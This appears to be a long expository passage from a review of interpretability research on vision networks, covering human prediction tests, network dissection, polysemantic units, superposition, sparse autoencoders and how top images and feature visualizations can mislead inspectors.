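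Researchers still have good reasons to test prediction. Zimmermann and colleagues argued in 2023 that their task closely resembles what inspectors do in practice, which is to look at top images and form an expectation. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* adds a philosophical reason. Nobody can give necessary and sufficient conditions for many everyday categories, so it treats interpretability as a matter of human judgement that researchers can only measure. Failure is also informative, even if success isn't, because people who can't predict a unit's response to a new photograph after studying its top images don't understand the unit well enough to explain the network's behaviour with it.

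*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, separates three things that an explanation might do for people: help them predict a model's behaviour, help them repair its errors, and lead them to the same interpretation. It defines the first as a difference:

$$\text{utility} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{with explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{without})$$

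By this measure, photographs helped by about 40 percentage points when people chose between two extreme images, but by only about seven when they had to say which part of an image mattered. The second task is closer to the causal claim implied by a unit's name. Participants were not asked to repair anything in any of these experiments.

### Current networks, and whether descriptions match

The newest studies mostly test directions found by sparse autoencoders, because of polysemantic units, so their results apply to single units only indirectly. Colin and colleagues studied the last layer of six vision transformers. Two were trained on class labels, and the other four (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3) were foundation models, which are general-purpose networks that other systems build on. They analyzed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

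Participants saw an optimized image and nine photographs that strongly excite a direction, with heat maps of where it is active. In one experiment, they then clicked on the spot in a new photograph where they expected the direction to be active. A click on a spot of average activation scored 50, and a click on the strongest spot scored 100. Participants could not answer by ruling out a second image, as they could in the older test. In the other experiment, participants described the direction in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A language program measured how similar in meaning different people's descriptions of the same direction were, with 1 meaning identical.

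| Network | Training | Location score | Similarity of descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Class labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Class labels | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B, which is the same size as the four foundation models, did better than all of them on both tasks. People could usually point to roughly the right place in every network, even where their descriptions differed. A similarity of 0.5 doesn't mean that half the people agreed, so comparing the networks' scores is more informative than the scores themselves.

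People gave their highest confidence ratings for DINOv2, even though it had the lowest location score and the least agreement between descriptions. Borowski and colleagues saw something similar on a small scale in 2020, when participants differed widely in how intuitive they found the same optimized images. An inspector's feeling of understanding a unit "quite well" may therefore be a poor guide to whether someone else would understand it the same way.

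Colin and colleagues found no relation between how interpretable a network is and how well it performs on other tasks. They compared only six networks, so they could detect only a very strong relation. A rank correlation among six items must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. Their result is therefore consistent with the negative correlation across 835 networks. They also found that directions active in one small area of the image were easier to interpret than those active across it. DINOv3, whose training encourages such local activity, scored higher than DINOv2.

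How clear a direction seems also depends on the pictures people see. In a pilot for *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models rated 100 randomly chosen directions from 1 to 4 and described what each set of generated images had in common, without knowing which method had produced the images. The people and both models gave their highest ratings to images from the study's own new method, although the directions were the same for every method. A low rating may therefore reflect poor images rather than an obscure direction. The 16 outside raters in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* were paid students with no specialized knowledge of the field, recruited to reduce bias. In an exploratory test, the automated score showed no systematic difference between a network's own units and sparse-autoencoder directions.

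Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compared several automated measures of interpretability on directions from three vision transformers. They also checked one of these, a new measure, in a user study. For the new measure, a program captions each patch of an image, a language model uses the captions and activations to explain what activates a direction, and a language model then predicts the activations on other images from that explanation. The established measures did not correlate with the new one or with one another. Two researchers could therefore use different measures on the same network and disagree about which of its directions people can interpret.

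## Is the single unit the right thing to inspect?

A layer's activations for an image are a list of numbers, which can be rewritten as a different list without losing information. For example, if two units have activations a and b, then a + b and a − b together contain the same information. Inspectors look at a and b because the network happens to compute them. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues argued in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that this is a poor reason, and that single units are no more meaningful than random combinations of units.

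Their test ranked images the network had not seen in training and looked at the top of the ranking:

$$x' = \arg\max_{x}\; \phi(x)\cdot v$$

Here φ(x) is the list of a layer's activations for image x, and v is a list of weights, one per unit. If v is 1 for one unit and 0 for the rest, the formula picks out the images that activate that unit most, which are the ones an inspector would look at. Szegedy and colleagues also tried random weights, which define a random direction in the space of activations. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The top photographs for random directions in AlexNet also seemed to belong together. The researchers concluded that the meaning lies in the layer's activations as a whole. On that view, the names in a catalogue of units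 might all be accurate, but another set of directions would give a very different catalogue that is just as good.

The evidence was thin. The researchers judged rows of top images by eye, without blind rating, and did not count how many directions passed. A random direction's top images may also look alike because similar photographs produce similar activations in every unit. Such photographs get similar weighted sums whatever the weights, so if one ranks at the top, the others rank near it.

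### Counting detectors in a rotated layer

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the judgement by eye with a count. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit k, a program finds the positions where the activation is in the unit's own top 0.5%, enlarges this map to the size of the image and compares it with the labels. The score for a concept c is the intersection over union:

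$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

M_k(x) is the set of pixels that the unit marks in image x, and L_c(x) is the set of pixels that have the label. A unit counts as a detector if its best score is above 0.04, and a layer's result is the number of different concepts its units detect.

That threshold is low. Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels in the whole collection and 1,000 pixels carry the label "lamp". An overlap of 77 pixels gives 77/1,923, or 0.04, so the unit can pass even though more than 90% of the pixels it marks aren't labeled "lamp". But a high threshold would reject some accurate detectors of common things. If grass covers 10% of all pixels, a unit that marks 0.5% of all pixels, all of them grass, scores only 0.05. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the order of the networks they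 compared.

They then tested the claim about random directions by rotating a layer. With two units, one for lamps (a) and one for beds (b), a rotation by 45 degrees gives

$$r_1 = 0.71a + 0.71b, \qquad r_2 = -0.71a + 0.71b$$

The first new number responds to both lamps and beds. The rotation loses no information, because 0.71r₁ − 0.71r₂ gives back a, and the next layer can do this subtraction with its weights. The rotated network therefore classifies every image exactly as before.

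Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on photographs of places, and the number of detected concepts fell by 80%. When they used partial rotations, larger ones reduced the number more. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on places and one on ImageNet, and the number dropped in both. They also retrained the layers above to test whether they could use the rotated outputs. Accuracy was 51.7% with rotation and 51.9% without.

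This is strong evidence that units are special in these layers. If every direction were as interpretable as a unit, rotating the axes would have changed which concepts the program found but not how many. The longer study also suggests why the top images had misled Szegedy and colleagues. The top images for the best rotated direction for heads looked highly consistent, but that direction matched the head labels less well over the whole dataset.

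But the experiment compares units only with random directions, each of which mixes all 256 units, so it doesn't show that units are better than carefully chosen directions. It also doesn't show that the network needs interpretable units, since the rotated network is just as accurate without most of them. The count leaves out anything that Broden has no label for, and an inspector may prefer a different name for the things it does label.

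Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, offer a reason why units might be special. The ReLU acts on each unit separately, which favors features that line up with units during training. They call a set of axes favored in this way a privileged basis. A transformer's running lists of numbers have none, because one could rotate the lists and adjust the weights that read and write them without changing what the network computes. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a single entry in such a list is interpretable. They add that a privileged basis encourages alignment but doesn't guarantee it. Batch normalization, a common training aid that rescales activations, may be an example of weaker alignment. Zhou and colleagues found that it raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but sharply reduced the number of concepts detected. They suspect that it lets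 the axes rotate more easily during training, but they didn't test this.

### Units with several meanings

A unit can be more interpretable than a random direction and still be hard to describe with a single label. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reported that units in a classifier's late layers tend to respond to several different concepts. For one of these units, the optimizer produced a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub regardless of where it started.

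The standard example in InceptionV1 is 4e:55, a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Before calling it polysemantic, an inspector has to rule out a hidden common cause. For example, the unit might detect pairs of shiny round things, such as a cat's eyes or a car's headlights, and so have a single meaning. Olah and colleagues ruled this out with optimized images, which show the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. If a pair of round shapes were enough, whiskers and bodywork would not increase the unit's activation, and legs would not appear. This is a good argument against any shared feature that is easy to see, but it does not rule out every possible one.

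A unit can have more than one kind of top image without being polysemantic. The dog-head units that respond to heads facing either way are detecting two cases of one subject, and Olah and colleagues count them as genuine detectors. In CLIP, nine of the 50 sampled units were polysemantic. The inspectors call units that join unrelated topics "conjoined", such as the unit for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip.

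Polysemantic units cause the most trouble when an inspector tries to interpret weights. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections. The inspector can't tell which of the 25 the network relies on, and training can't adjust one without changing the others.

A circuit in InceptionV1 suggests that such units can arise even when training has separated the two things they respond to. Layer mixed4c has a clean car detector, which combines windows above with wheels below. Its signal goes to several units in the next layer that seem to be mainly for detecting other things, particularly dogs. The network had therefore separated cars from dogs before mixing them again. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and think it saves units for more important tasks. The network rarely needs to recognize a car and a dog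 at the same spot, so a later layer can still tell which of them was there.

### Three features in two units

In a made-up example, units A and B store three features. A dog gives them activations of (1, 0), a cat (0, 1) and a car (0.6, 0.8). Each pair is a direction of length 1. A unit in the next layer reads a feature by using that feature's direction as its weights, adding a bias of −0.8 and applying the ReLU. For a car, the weighted sums are 0.6 for "dog", 0.8 for "cat" and 0.6×0.6 + 0.8×0.8 = 1 for "car". The bias brings the first two to zero or below, so only the "car" unit is active after the ReLU.

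| In the image | A, B | Weighted sums (dog, cat, car) | Readouts (dog, cat, car) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0.6 | 0.2, 0, 0 |
| Cat | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0.8 | 0, 0.2, 0 |
| Car | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0, 0, 0.2 |
| Dog and car | 1.6, 0.8 | 1.6, 0.8, 1.6 | 0.8, 0, 0.8 |
| Dog and cat | 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1.4 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |

With one feature at a time, the readouts are right. A dog with a car also gives the right pair, but both readouts are four times too high. A dog with a cat produces a readout for a car that isn't there, three times as strong as the readout for a real car. How much this matters depends on how often it happens. If dogs and cats each appear at one position in a hundred, independently of each other, they coincide at one in ten thousand, and false cars at that rate may be acceptable in exchange for an extra feature.

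An inspector who looked at these units one at a time would find that A responds to dogs and cars, and B to cats and cars. Both would seem polysemantic, although each of the three directions corresponds to a single concept.

Real layers have far more than two units, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a layer grows exponentially with its width. In a layer of 256 units, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.06. Such directions interfere with each other only slightly, and the ReLU can remove much of that interference.

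Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements without anyone designing them. They trained a tiny network to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones, each on its own axis, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The data were artificial, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks.

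Zhou and colleagues' experiments with wider layers fit the idea that features share units because a layer has too few units. When they removed AlexNet's final fully connected layers and tripled its last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units, the program found many more concepts, while the network's accuracy stayed about the same. Widening the layer to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few more concepts. Zhou and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may not be able to separate any more concepts, or that more concepts may not help with the task.

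*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) raises a problem with directions also. If a direction has a fixed meaning, a stronger activation along it should mean more of the same thing. But scaling an activation can switch units in later layers on or off. In the example above, doubling the dog signal gives (2, 0) and raises the readout for "car" from 0 to 0.4. A direction may therefore have a reliable meaning only within a certain range of activation strengths.

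### Finding the directions with a sparse autoencoder

In the example, we know the three directions because we chose them. In a real layer somebody has to find them, and most recent work uses a sparse autoencoder. An encoder turns the layer's activations x into a longer list z, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from it:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

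Each column of the decoder's weights is a direction, and each entry of z is the activation along one of them. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, expands 768 numbers per image patch into 8,192. Training minimizes a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k |z_k|$$

The first part penalizes errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalizes the total activation along all directions, so it favours explanations that use few directions. λ sets the balance between the two. Other versions drop the second penalty and keep only the K largest entries of z.

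The car in the earlier example has activations of (0.6, 0.8). Using the axes of the two units, the autoencoder would represent it as 0.6 of A and 0.8 of B, with a penalty of 1.4. A direction for cars lowers the penalty to 1, because the autoencoder then uses 1 of that direction and nothing else. Over many images, the penalty therefore pushes one of the learned directions towards "car", even though nobody has labelled any cars.

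The same arithmetic shows how the method can go wrong. A dog and a cat together give (1, 1), and the true explanation, 1 of each, has a penalty of 2. But 1.25 of "car" and 0.25 of "dog" give the same activations with a penalty of 1.5. The loss is lower for the false explanation because the penalty depends on the total amount used, and no term measures whether the explanation is true.

### What inspection of InceptionV1 had missed

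Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the five early layers that Olah's team had catalogued, using activations from ten positions in each training image. The team had been unable to categorize unit 44 of conv2d1. The autoencoder split it into directions for brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrasts and complex Gabors. Unit 3b:376 responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side. The directions that contribute most to it include one for boundaries in general and another for boundaries with fur.

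The clearest results are for curves, which Gorton tested with drawn stimuli like those Olah's team had used. Some of the learned directions closely matched the known curve units. Others responded to curves at angles that the family of ten doesn't cover. The layer had been detecting those curves without any single unit doing so, which months of work on the units hadn't revealed.

Gorton also examined 3b:359, which responds to curves at two very different angles. The autoencoder split this unit mainly into three directions, one for each angle and a combined one for both. To check whether the combined direction was a failure of the method, she trained two more autoencoders with a larger λ. The combined direction grew weaker and the two single-angle directions grew stronger. This supports the view that the unit combines two separate features. It also means the list of features in a layer depends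 partly on a setting the researcher chooses.

Gorton describes the study as a very early report that gives examples, not a systematic comparison. She had also trained on only one branch of mixed3a and one of mixed3b, assuming that a feature would stay within the branch whose filter size suited it best. When she later trained on all the branches of mixed3b together, no feature lay entirely in the 5×5 branch, and even the most concentrated had only about 80% of its positive weight there. Curve directions were among the most concentrated, so the best-known family in the network is not typical of how its features are stored. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* also gives examples of superposition across layers. In those cases, even inspecting a direction within one layer would miss part of the feature.

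### The best directions and the average ones

Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measured how much the method helps in CLIP. They scored how monosemantic (the opposite of polysemantic) each unit is by averaging the similarity between pairs of images, as measured by another network, usually DINOv2, with more weight on pairs in which both images activate the unit strongly. To check the score against human judgement, they showed online workers the top 16 images for each of two units or directions and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. The majority of three workers agreed with the score in 79% of 1,000 such comparisons. Agreement was about 56% when the two scores were close and over 90% when they were far apart.

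In CLIP's last layer, no original unit scored above 0.01. With an autoencoder of the same width, the best direction scored 0.82, and with one 64 times as wide, 1.00. The averages are much less impressive:

| Last layer of CLIP | Best score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original units | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, same width | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| Autoencoder, 4 times as wide | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Autoencoder, 64 times as wide | 1.00 | 0.13 |

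A very wide autoencoder thus has some excellent directions and many poor ones. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) reports a similar gap. Across its four types of autoencoder, the best scores ranged from 0.88 to 0.96, while the averages ranged from 0.05 to 0.35. The study's own design scored highest on both measures.

The comparison with the original units is also less fair than it looks. Their best and worst scores are both 0.01, and it would be odd if every unit in a layer were equally bad. The likely cause is the score's weighting, which rescales each unit's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A unit whose activations spread evenly around a middle value then gives an ordinary image a weight of about 0.5. A pair of ordinary images counts a quarter as much as the top pair, but there are vastly more such pairs, so the score ends up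 close to the average similarity of two random photographs. A sparse direction avoids this because it is zero for most images. When similarity was measured with CLIP instead of DINOv2, the directions still scored higher, but by a much smaller margin, averaging between 0.54 and 0.62 against 0.48 for the original units. Most of the "original units" were also entries in a transformer's running lists, which have no privileged basis, so the result is weak evidence about the units of a convolutional network.

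Better evidence came from changing the directions' activations. Pach and colleagues attached an autoencoder to the CLIP image encoder inside LLaVA, a language model that accepts images. They gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. As they raised the activation along a direction they had named "pencil", the poem took on attributes of pencils and eventually was only about pencils. They then raised 1,000 directions one at a time and asked for a single word describing the white image. The similarity between the word and the direction's top images rose from 0.212 to 0.259. The similarity was 0.283 between photographs and their correct class names, and 0.185 for random pairings. On average, a direction's top images indicate what raising that direction makes LLaVA describe.

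### Do the directions belong to the network?

An autoencoder that reconstructs a layer's activations accurately may still find directions that mean nothing to a person. Chiaburu and colleagues trained 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision transformer and dataset, and all of them accounted for 89% to 99% of the variance in the activations. However, the activations that the language model predicted from its explanations had an average correlation of only 0.02 to 0.43 with the real ones.

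Some of that shortfall may come from the test, which describes image patches in short captions and loses whatever the captions leave out. The check against human participants was small, covering two directions, one for branches and one for water, with 14 images in the main comparison. People's scores correlated with the program's at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). But the general criticism doesn't depend on these numbers, because an autoencoder can have many directions, use few at a time and keep them nearly unrelated without any of them matching a human concept.

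Chiaburu and colleagues also cite several studies, including *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for the finding that learned directions are fragile and unstable. This is a serious objection to treating these directions as parts of the network. A unit of InceptionV1 is the same for everyone who downloads the network, whereas a learned direction can depend on λ, the width of the autoencoder and the training run. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), which they also cite, favours looking for continuous ranges of related patterns instead of single directions. One such range is the angle of a curve, which the ten curve detectors divide among them.

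*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) points out that more decisive tests often require images that isolate the effect of one visual attribute. It is much harder to produce a photograph of the same bird with a different beak than to draw a curve at a new angle. One set of bird pictures has controlled substitutions, but its makers designed it for a different kind of model.

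The directions a sparse autoencoder produces are only numbered, so they also have to be named. Gorton named hers from optimized images and from photographs at ten levels of activation, and Pach and colleagues named one "pencil" after looking at the images that most activated it. Any doubt about naming a unit from its images therefore applies to directions too, and there are more of them to name. The autoencoder in the pencil experiment has 65,536 directions for a single layer, more than six times the number of units in all of InceptionV1.

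## Can the images that excite a unit most mislead the inspector?

Inspectors usually name a unit or direction after looking at the images that excite it most, which show only its rare, highest activations. At lower activations, the unit may respond to something else, or to nothing a person can name. The object in the top images may also appear in many photographs that leave the unit inactive. A name can therefore fit every image the inspector saw and still describe the unit badly.

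### A unit that seems to detect teapots

Suppose a program runs a million photographs, 10,000 of which contain a teapot, through a network and records one unit's activation for each.

| Activation | Average activation | Photographs | With a teapot | Share with a teapot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10 | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |
| Weak | 2 | 99,000 | 4,950 | 5% |
| None | 0 | 900,000 | 4,100 | 0.5% |

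An inspector who drew nine photographs at random from the strong group would see only teapots 63% of the time. But that group contains only 1% of the photographs that activate the unit, and fewer than 10% of the teapots. Teapots account for about 9% of the unit's total output (19,400 of 208,000), and 41% of teapots don't activate it at all.

The unit does carry some information about teapots, since a photograph that activates it has a 5.9% chance of showing one, compared with 1% for photographs in general. It might detect spouts, or a kind of glaze. "Teapot detector" is the wrong name for it, but the inspector couldn't learn that from the top images.

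### The butterfly units of AlexNet

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) looked for this problem in real units. ImageNet's labels let them count the objects a unit misses as well as those it picks out. They studied about 5,200 units from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and the two fully connected layers above it, fc6 and fc7, using the 721,536 photographs that AlexNet classified correctly. Each unit in fc6 and fc7 has one activation for the whole image instead of a map.

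Zhou and colleagues had called a unit an object detector if one theme fitted more than 75% of its 60 strongest images. Gale and colleagues approximated this precision score with the largest share of the top 60 that came from a single ImageNet class. They also calculated an index called CCMAS, which compares the unit's average activation for a class A with its average for everything else:

$$\text{CCMAS} = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}}$$

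Other measures came from signal detection. The hit rate is the share of images in the class that activate a unit above a threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all other images that do. Informedness is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, and each unit's threshold is set to maximize it.

Unit 1199 in fc6, one of the most selective units, seems to detect monarch butterflies. The last column of the table shows the score that a perfect detector, active for every monarch and nothing else, would get.

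| Measure | Unit fc6.1199 | Perfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| Monarchs among the 60 strongest images | 98% | 100% |
| Share of all monarchs that are in those 60 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| CCMAS | 0.92 | 1 |
| Highest informedness | 0.82 | 1 |
| Monarchs with an activation of zero | 5.8% | 0% |

In the second row, only 59 of the 1,241 monarchs are among the top 60 images. Gale and colleagues cite this against the unit, but even a perfect detector would have only 60 monarchs there. A fairer test is to lower the threshold until the first image of something else appears, then measure the share of the class found so far. The best unit in the network on this test, another monarch unit, found only 8% of the monarchs.

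Most images above the threshold don't show monarchs, despite the informedness of 0.82, because monarchs are rare. If 92% of monarchs and 10% of other images exceeded the threshold, the informedness would be 0.82, but the images above the threshold would include about 1,140 monarchs and 72,000 other images. Over 98% of them would therefore show something else. Gale and colleagues put the figure at more than 99%. They sometimes call this the false-alarm rate, but by their own definition this unit's false-alarm rate can't be higher than 18%.

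A unit that is a poor detector can still provide useful evidence, so a network can recognize butterflies well even if none of its units can do so alone. At the rates assumed above, a monarch is about nine times as likely as another image to exceed the threshold. If three such units with independent errors all exceeded their thresholds, the odds of a monarch would rise from about 1:580 to slightly better than even.

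Gale and colleagues accept that what counts as an "object detector" is partly a matter of terminology. One standard they consider reasonable is that some threshold must give more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. Unit fc6.1199 fails at both thresholds they report, with too many misses at the strict one and too many false alarms at the loose one. They conclude that it responds to unknown features that are more common in monarchs than in other classes. None of the units they examined responded more strongly to every image of a class than to any other image, unlike some units in small recurrent networks trained to remember lists of words, which do separate classes this way.

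Their comparison also shows how much a unit's name can depend on the measure. Unit 0 of fc7 has a CCMAS of 0.813 for "maypole" and 0.808 for "chainsaw", but the most common class among the images that excite it most is "orangutan", at 14%. CCMAS can reach its maximum of 1 for a unit whose activation is zero for all but one photograph in the dataset.

A unit's top images can also leave out a class it responds to. In a version of InceptionV1 trained on ImageNet, Gale and colleagues examined the unit that best matched pixels labelled "bus" in Bau and colleagues' test. Its average activation was 72.5 for bus images and 22.8 for non-bus images. Yet none of the 100 images that activated it most had a bus label, and 82% of non-bus images activated it to some degree. An inspector who saw only the top images would have had no reason to mention buses.

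Two features of these tests make units look less selective than they are. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, so a bus unit's response to a bus in the background of a street scene counts as a false alarm. Many of the classes are also narrow. A good detector for dog heads would seem to raise false alarms for every breed but one, and a unit for butterflies in general would seem to do so for every species but one. Gale and colleagues avoided this second problem for buses by pooling three classes, but not for monarchs. Neither problem explains why the monarch unit does not respond at all to some monarchs.

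### The same error in a language model

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found that the top examples for a neuron in BERT, a language model, depend on where the sentences come from. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most excited neuron 221 of the last layer were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they were about events and began with a date, and in novels they were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who looked at only one of these collections would have found a clear pattern and had no reason to doubt it.

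To see how common this is, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for single neurons and in 14% of the random sets. Across four collections, neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each.

Random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did. These neurons are entries in a transformer's running list of numbers, which has no privileged basis, so there was little reason to expect them to produce patterns more often than other directions. The study is therefore weak evidence about the units of a convolutional network, but its warning about datasets applies there too. Inspectors have named most of InceptionV1's units from ImageNet photographs, and a unit that seems to detect dogs in those photographs might get another name from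 a collection with few dogs.

### Are optimized images any safer?

Feature visualization optimizes an image to activate a unit as strongly as any image can, so it goes even further into the tail of the unit's activations than choosing from a collection of photographs does. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether InceptionV1 processes such images the same way as photographs. They optimized images for units in the last layer, because each of those stands for one class and it is clear what it should detect. If the optimized image for "cat" shows what makes the network recognize cats, it should activate much the same units in the earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

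For each layer, they calculated how similar two images' activations are, using a rank correlation, and put the result on a scale:

$$\text{score} = \frac{s_{\text{vis}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}$$

Here s_vis measures the similarity between an optimized image and photographs of its class, s_same the similarity between photographs of the same class, and s_diff the similarity between photographs of different classes. If the class is cats, a score of 1 means the optimized image resembles photographs of cats as much as they resemble one another, and a score of 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does.

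The score stayed near 0 through the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that an optimized image may differ from photographs in edges and textures, but the scores were also low in middle layers, where the two should at least share object parts. They conclude that feature visualization doesn't explain how the network processes natural images.

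That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. Any two photographs share features that an optimized image lacks, such as natural colours and lighting. An optimized image of a cat could score lower for lacking these and higher for having whiskers and ears, and the two effects could cancel to give a score near 0. Comparing it with photographs of cats and then with photographs of aeroplanes would help separate the two effects. The test also concerns units in the last layer, while inspectors mostly use the method on units in earlier layers, which are closer to the pixels.

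The test also does not refute the argument that every change the optimizer makes is there because it raised the activation. The pattern in the optimized image does excite the unit, but it remains uncertain whether the same pattern excites it in photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what an inspector could ever be sure of from the images that excite a unit most and least. The vertical-edge filter from the first section shows the difficulty. Its left column has weights of 1, 1 and 1. Replace them with 2.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and leave the rest alone:

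```
  original         altered
 1  0 -1         2.8  0 -1
 1  0 -1         0.1  0 -1
 1  0 -1         0.1  0 -1
```

Both filters give their highest score, 3, when the left column is white and the right column is black, and their lowest, −3, for the reverse. An inspector who sees only these extremes therefore cannot tell the filters apart. But a patch that is black except for a white pixel in the top left corner scores 1 with the first filter and 2.8 with the second.

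Someone who knows only a unit's highest and lowest activations can guess the midpoint for any new image and be wrong by at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, also seeing the two extreme images can't guarantee a smaller error. For any rule the inspector uses to turn those images into predictions, there is a function with the same extremes on which the rule does at least as badly as the midpoint. The extremes can't even guarantee a correct answer to whether a new image's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. This remains true if the inspector knows that the activation only ever rises as each input rises. A guarantee requires much stronger knowledge, for example that the function is a straight line with one input.

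These are worst cases, and training may rarely produce units that behave this way. The proof doesn't establish how often a prediction from an optimized image would be wrong in practice, and it assumes that the inspector has no other information. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations misrepresent what its units do.

### Choosing the name and the example

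Inspectors can disagree about a name even when they agree about the images. In drawn stimuli, unit 4a:406 of InceptionV1 looked like a detector for upward-facing curves, but photographs of cups and pans led Olah's team to correct the name to tilted-circle detector. An inspector therefore shouldn't simply trust drawings over photographs.

"Upward curve", "tilted circle" and "top of a cup" all fit those photographs. A coin lying on a table could help to separate the last two, because it is a tilted circle but not a cup, but a moderate response to the coin would fit either name. The team calls this a good example of how subjective interpretation can be. It finds that units for abstract shapes and units for objects are separate in most of the network, but that mixed4a is a transition from one kind to the other, where the inspector has to make a judgement call.

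Inspectors also choose which units to publish. Among thousands of units, some will have tidy top images, and those make the best illustrations. *Zoom In* introduces its first claim with three clear examples, and Olah and colleagues then warn that they may be giving "an overly rosy picture" before turning to the unit that responds to both cats and cars. The published overview of CLIP's units shows each unit as a single optimized image, either ordinary or faceted, whichever illustrates it better. The team chose the labels after looking at hundreds of images per unit, but the overview shows readers only one.

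Selected examples can show that clear units exist, but not how common they are. For that, inspectors need a random sample, like the 50 CLIP units that Goh's team classified or the random units in the experiments with human participants. Selection strengthens the monarch result, however, because Gale and colleagues highlighted some of the most selective units they could find, and even these failed.

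### Which objections the inspectors can answer

Inspectors have three main ways to avoid being misled. They sample images from across a unit's whole activation range, label those images without seeing the activations, and require several methods to agree.

Sampling the whole range of activations directly addresses the teapot problem, and is how Goh's team found the East Africa unit's response to ethnicity. It doesn't show how many instances of its subject a unit misses. Gale's team could count missed monarchs because they are labelled in ImageNet, but nobody has labelled all the curves in ImageNet.

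Blind labelling guards against wishful thinking, but it can't correct a biased choice of images. The annotators in the BERT study didn't know which sets of sentences were random. They still found patterns that disappeared in the next collection, because the sentences they saw did contain those patterns.

Critics are most willing to accept an interpretation when different methods agree on it. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore, not to confirm, and always combining it with other evidence, such as photographs from the dataset. But agreement is weaker evidence when the methods can fail in the same way. The top photographs and the optimized image both come from the extreme end of a unit's range, so they can agree perfectly without showing what the unit responds to in the middle of that range. Olah and colleagues therefore seem too confident in this pair when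 nobody has examined the unit's weaker responses.

Drawn stimuli and weights add more evidence, because neither depends on finding extreme images. The weights are especially useful against the theoretical objection because they determine a unit's response to every combination of inputs from the previous layer, not just the strongest one. Reading them would immediately show the difference between the two edge filters. Olah and colleagues argue that for a small enough circuit, claims about its behaviour become questions of mathematical reasoning, although such claims cover much less than claims about the whole network. But to interpret a deeper unit's weights, the inspector also has to name its inputs, and most of those names come from top images.

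Few units have been fully inspected. Nick Cammarata labelled more than 1,500 images for Goh and colleagues to produce the plots for three CLIP units, or about 500 images each. At that rate, covering all of the layer's roughly 2,560 units would take about 1.3 million labels.

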